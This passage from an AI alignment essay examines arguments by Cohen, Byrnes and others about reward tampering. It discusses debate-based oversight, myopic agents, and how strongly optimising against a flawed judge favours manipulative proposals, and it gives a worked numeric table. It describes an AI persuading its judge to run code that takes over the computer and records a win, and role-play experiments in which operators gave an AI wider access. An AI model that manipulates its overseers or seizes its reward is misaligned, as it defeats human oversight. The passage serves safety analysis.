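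The stepwise scheme weakens the argument more directly, by undermining assumption 4. If Alice cares only about the next verdict, an experiment with the computer's memory uses up much of what she cares about, and she never benefits from what she learns. Cohen accepts that short-sightedness casts serious doubt on this assumption. He has also designed a short-sighted agent that shares a sealed room with its human operator until each episode ends, which is meant to break assumption 5. He expects most developers to prefer agents that plan far ahead, because they are more useful.

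His view of debate is much harsher. A debater could persuade the judge to run a program that takes over the computer and records a win. In role-playing experiments by Eliezer Yudkowsky that Cohen cites, two of the three people playing the operator agreed to give the supposed AI wider access. An opponent makes this harder, but Cohen compares relying on that to expecting neither basketball team to score because the other team is defending. If each debate independently had an 80 per cent chance of staying safe, the chance that all of 20 debates would is

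0.8²⁰ ≈ 1%

The 80 per cent is illustrative, and a judge who can only enter a score would be harder to use this way. But an agent that learns for years would take part in thousands of debates, so even a tiny risk in each would matter. Cutting off the reward after each step reduces the incentive to tamper with later verdicts, but Alice still gains from tampering with the current one.

### A mild push and a strong one

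Training on human ratings has produced fairly well-behaved chatbots, even though rewards are easy to exploit. *Foom & Doom 2* explains this by how little of a chatbot's behaviour the reward has to create, since pretraining has already supplied most of it. Byrnes illustrates this with rough, partly invented odds of a model writing a hard mathematical proof. A random network might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance. Pretraining raises the chance to 0.1 per cent, human feedback to 1 per cent, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30 per cent.

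Each doubling of the chance counts as one bit of selection. In this example, pretraining supplies about 156 bits, human feedback 3, and the final stage 5. Reward therefore mostly selects among things the model had already learned from people.

Developers can also limit the push explicitly by penalising distance from the pretrained model. If π₀(a) is the pretrained model's probability of making proposal a, r(a) is its reward, and β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

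π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp(r(a) / β)

Suppose the lidar agent were such a model, and a flawed judge gave a sensible proposal 1, an exaggerated one 1.5 and a manipulative one 3:

| Proposal | Before training | Mild push (β = 1) | Strong push (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 90% | 84.5% | 0.002% |
| Exaggerated | 9.99% | 15.5% | 0.03% |
| Manipulative | 0.01% | 0.07% | 99.97% |

The judge makes the same mistake whether the model is optimized mildly or strongly for its verdicts. Under mild optimization the model stays close to what it learned from people, but the mistake determines nearly everything the model does when the optimization is strong.

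Even a mild push has weaknesses. Farquhar and colleagues note that distance from the starting model doesn't measure danger, and that developers have no good way to set the penalty if they can't see the cheating. Cohen adds that in an unfamiliar situation, a model that imitates people will be unsure what a person would do, so it will give some probability to many different actions. Training can then lead the agent to an extreme action without moving it far from the starting model. An agent designing new technology would be in unfamiliar situations much of the time.

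A brain-like agent has no such starting point. It behaves randomly before training, so reward has to supply all 164 bits in Byrnes's example. Keeping the agent close to its original behaviour would keep it useless. Byrnes says a weak learning algorithm with a faulty reward may end up printing "bean bean bean", whereas a powerful one would pursue the faulty goal intelligently.

Kenton and colleagues' debate training was at the mild end of this range because it used a pretrained model and problems that didn't affect one another. Developers could likewise remove the lidar agent's reward for making later debates easier to win by cutting off its updates after each proposal. But to get the protection of pretraining, they would have to start from a model that imitates people, and the agent would then no longer be the kind Byrnes describes.
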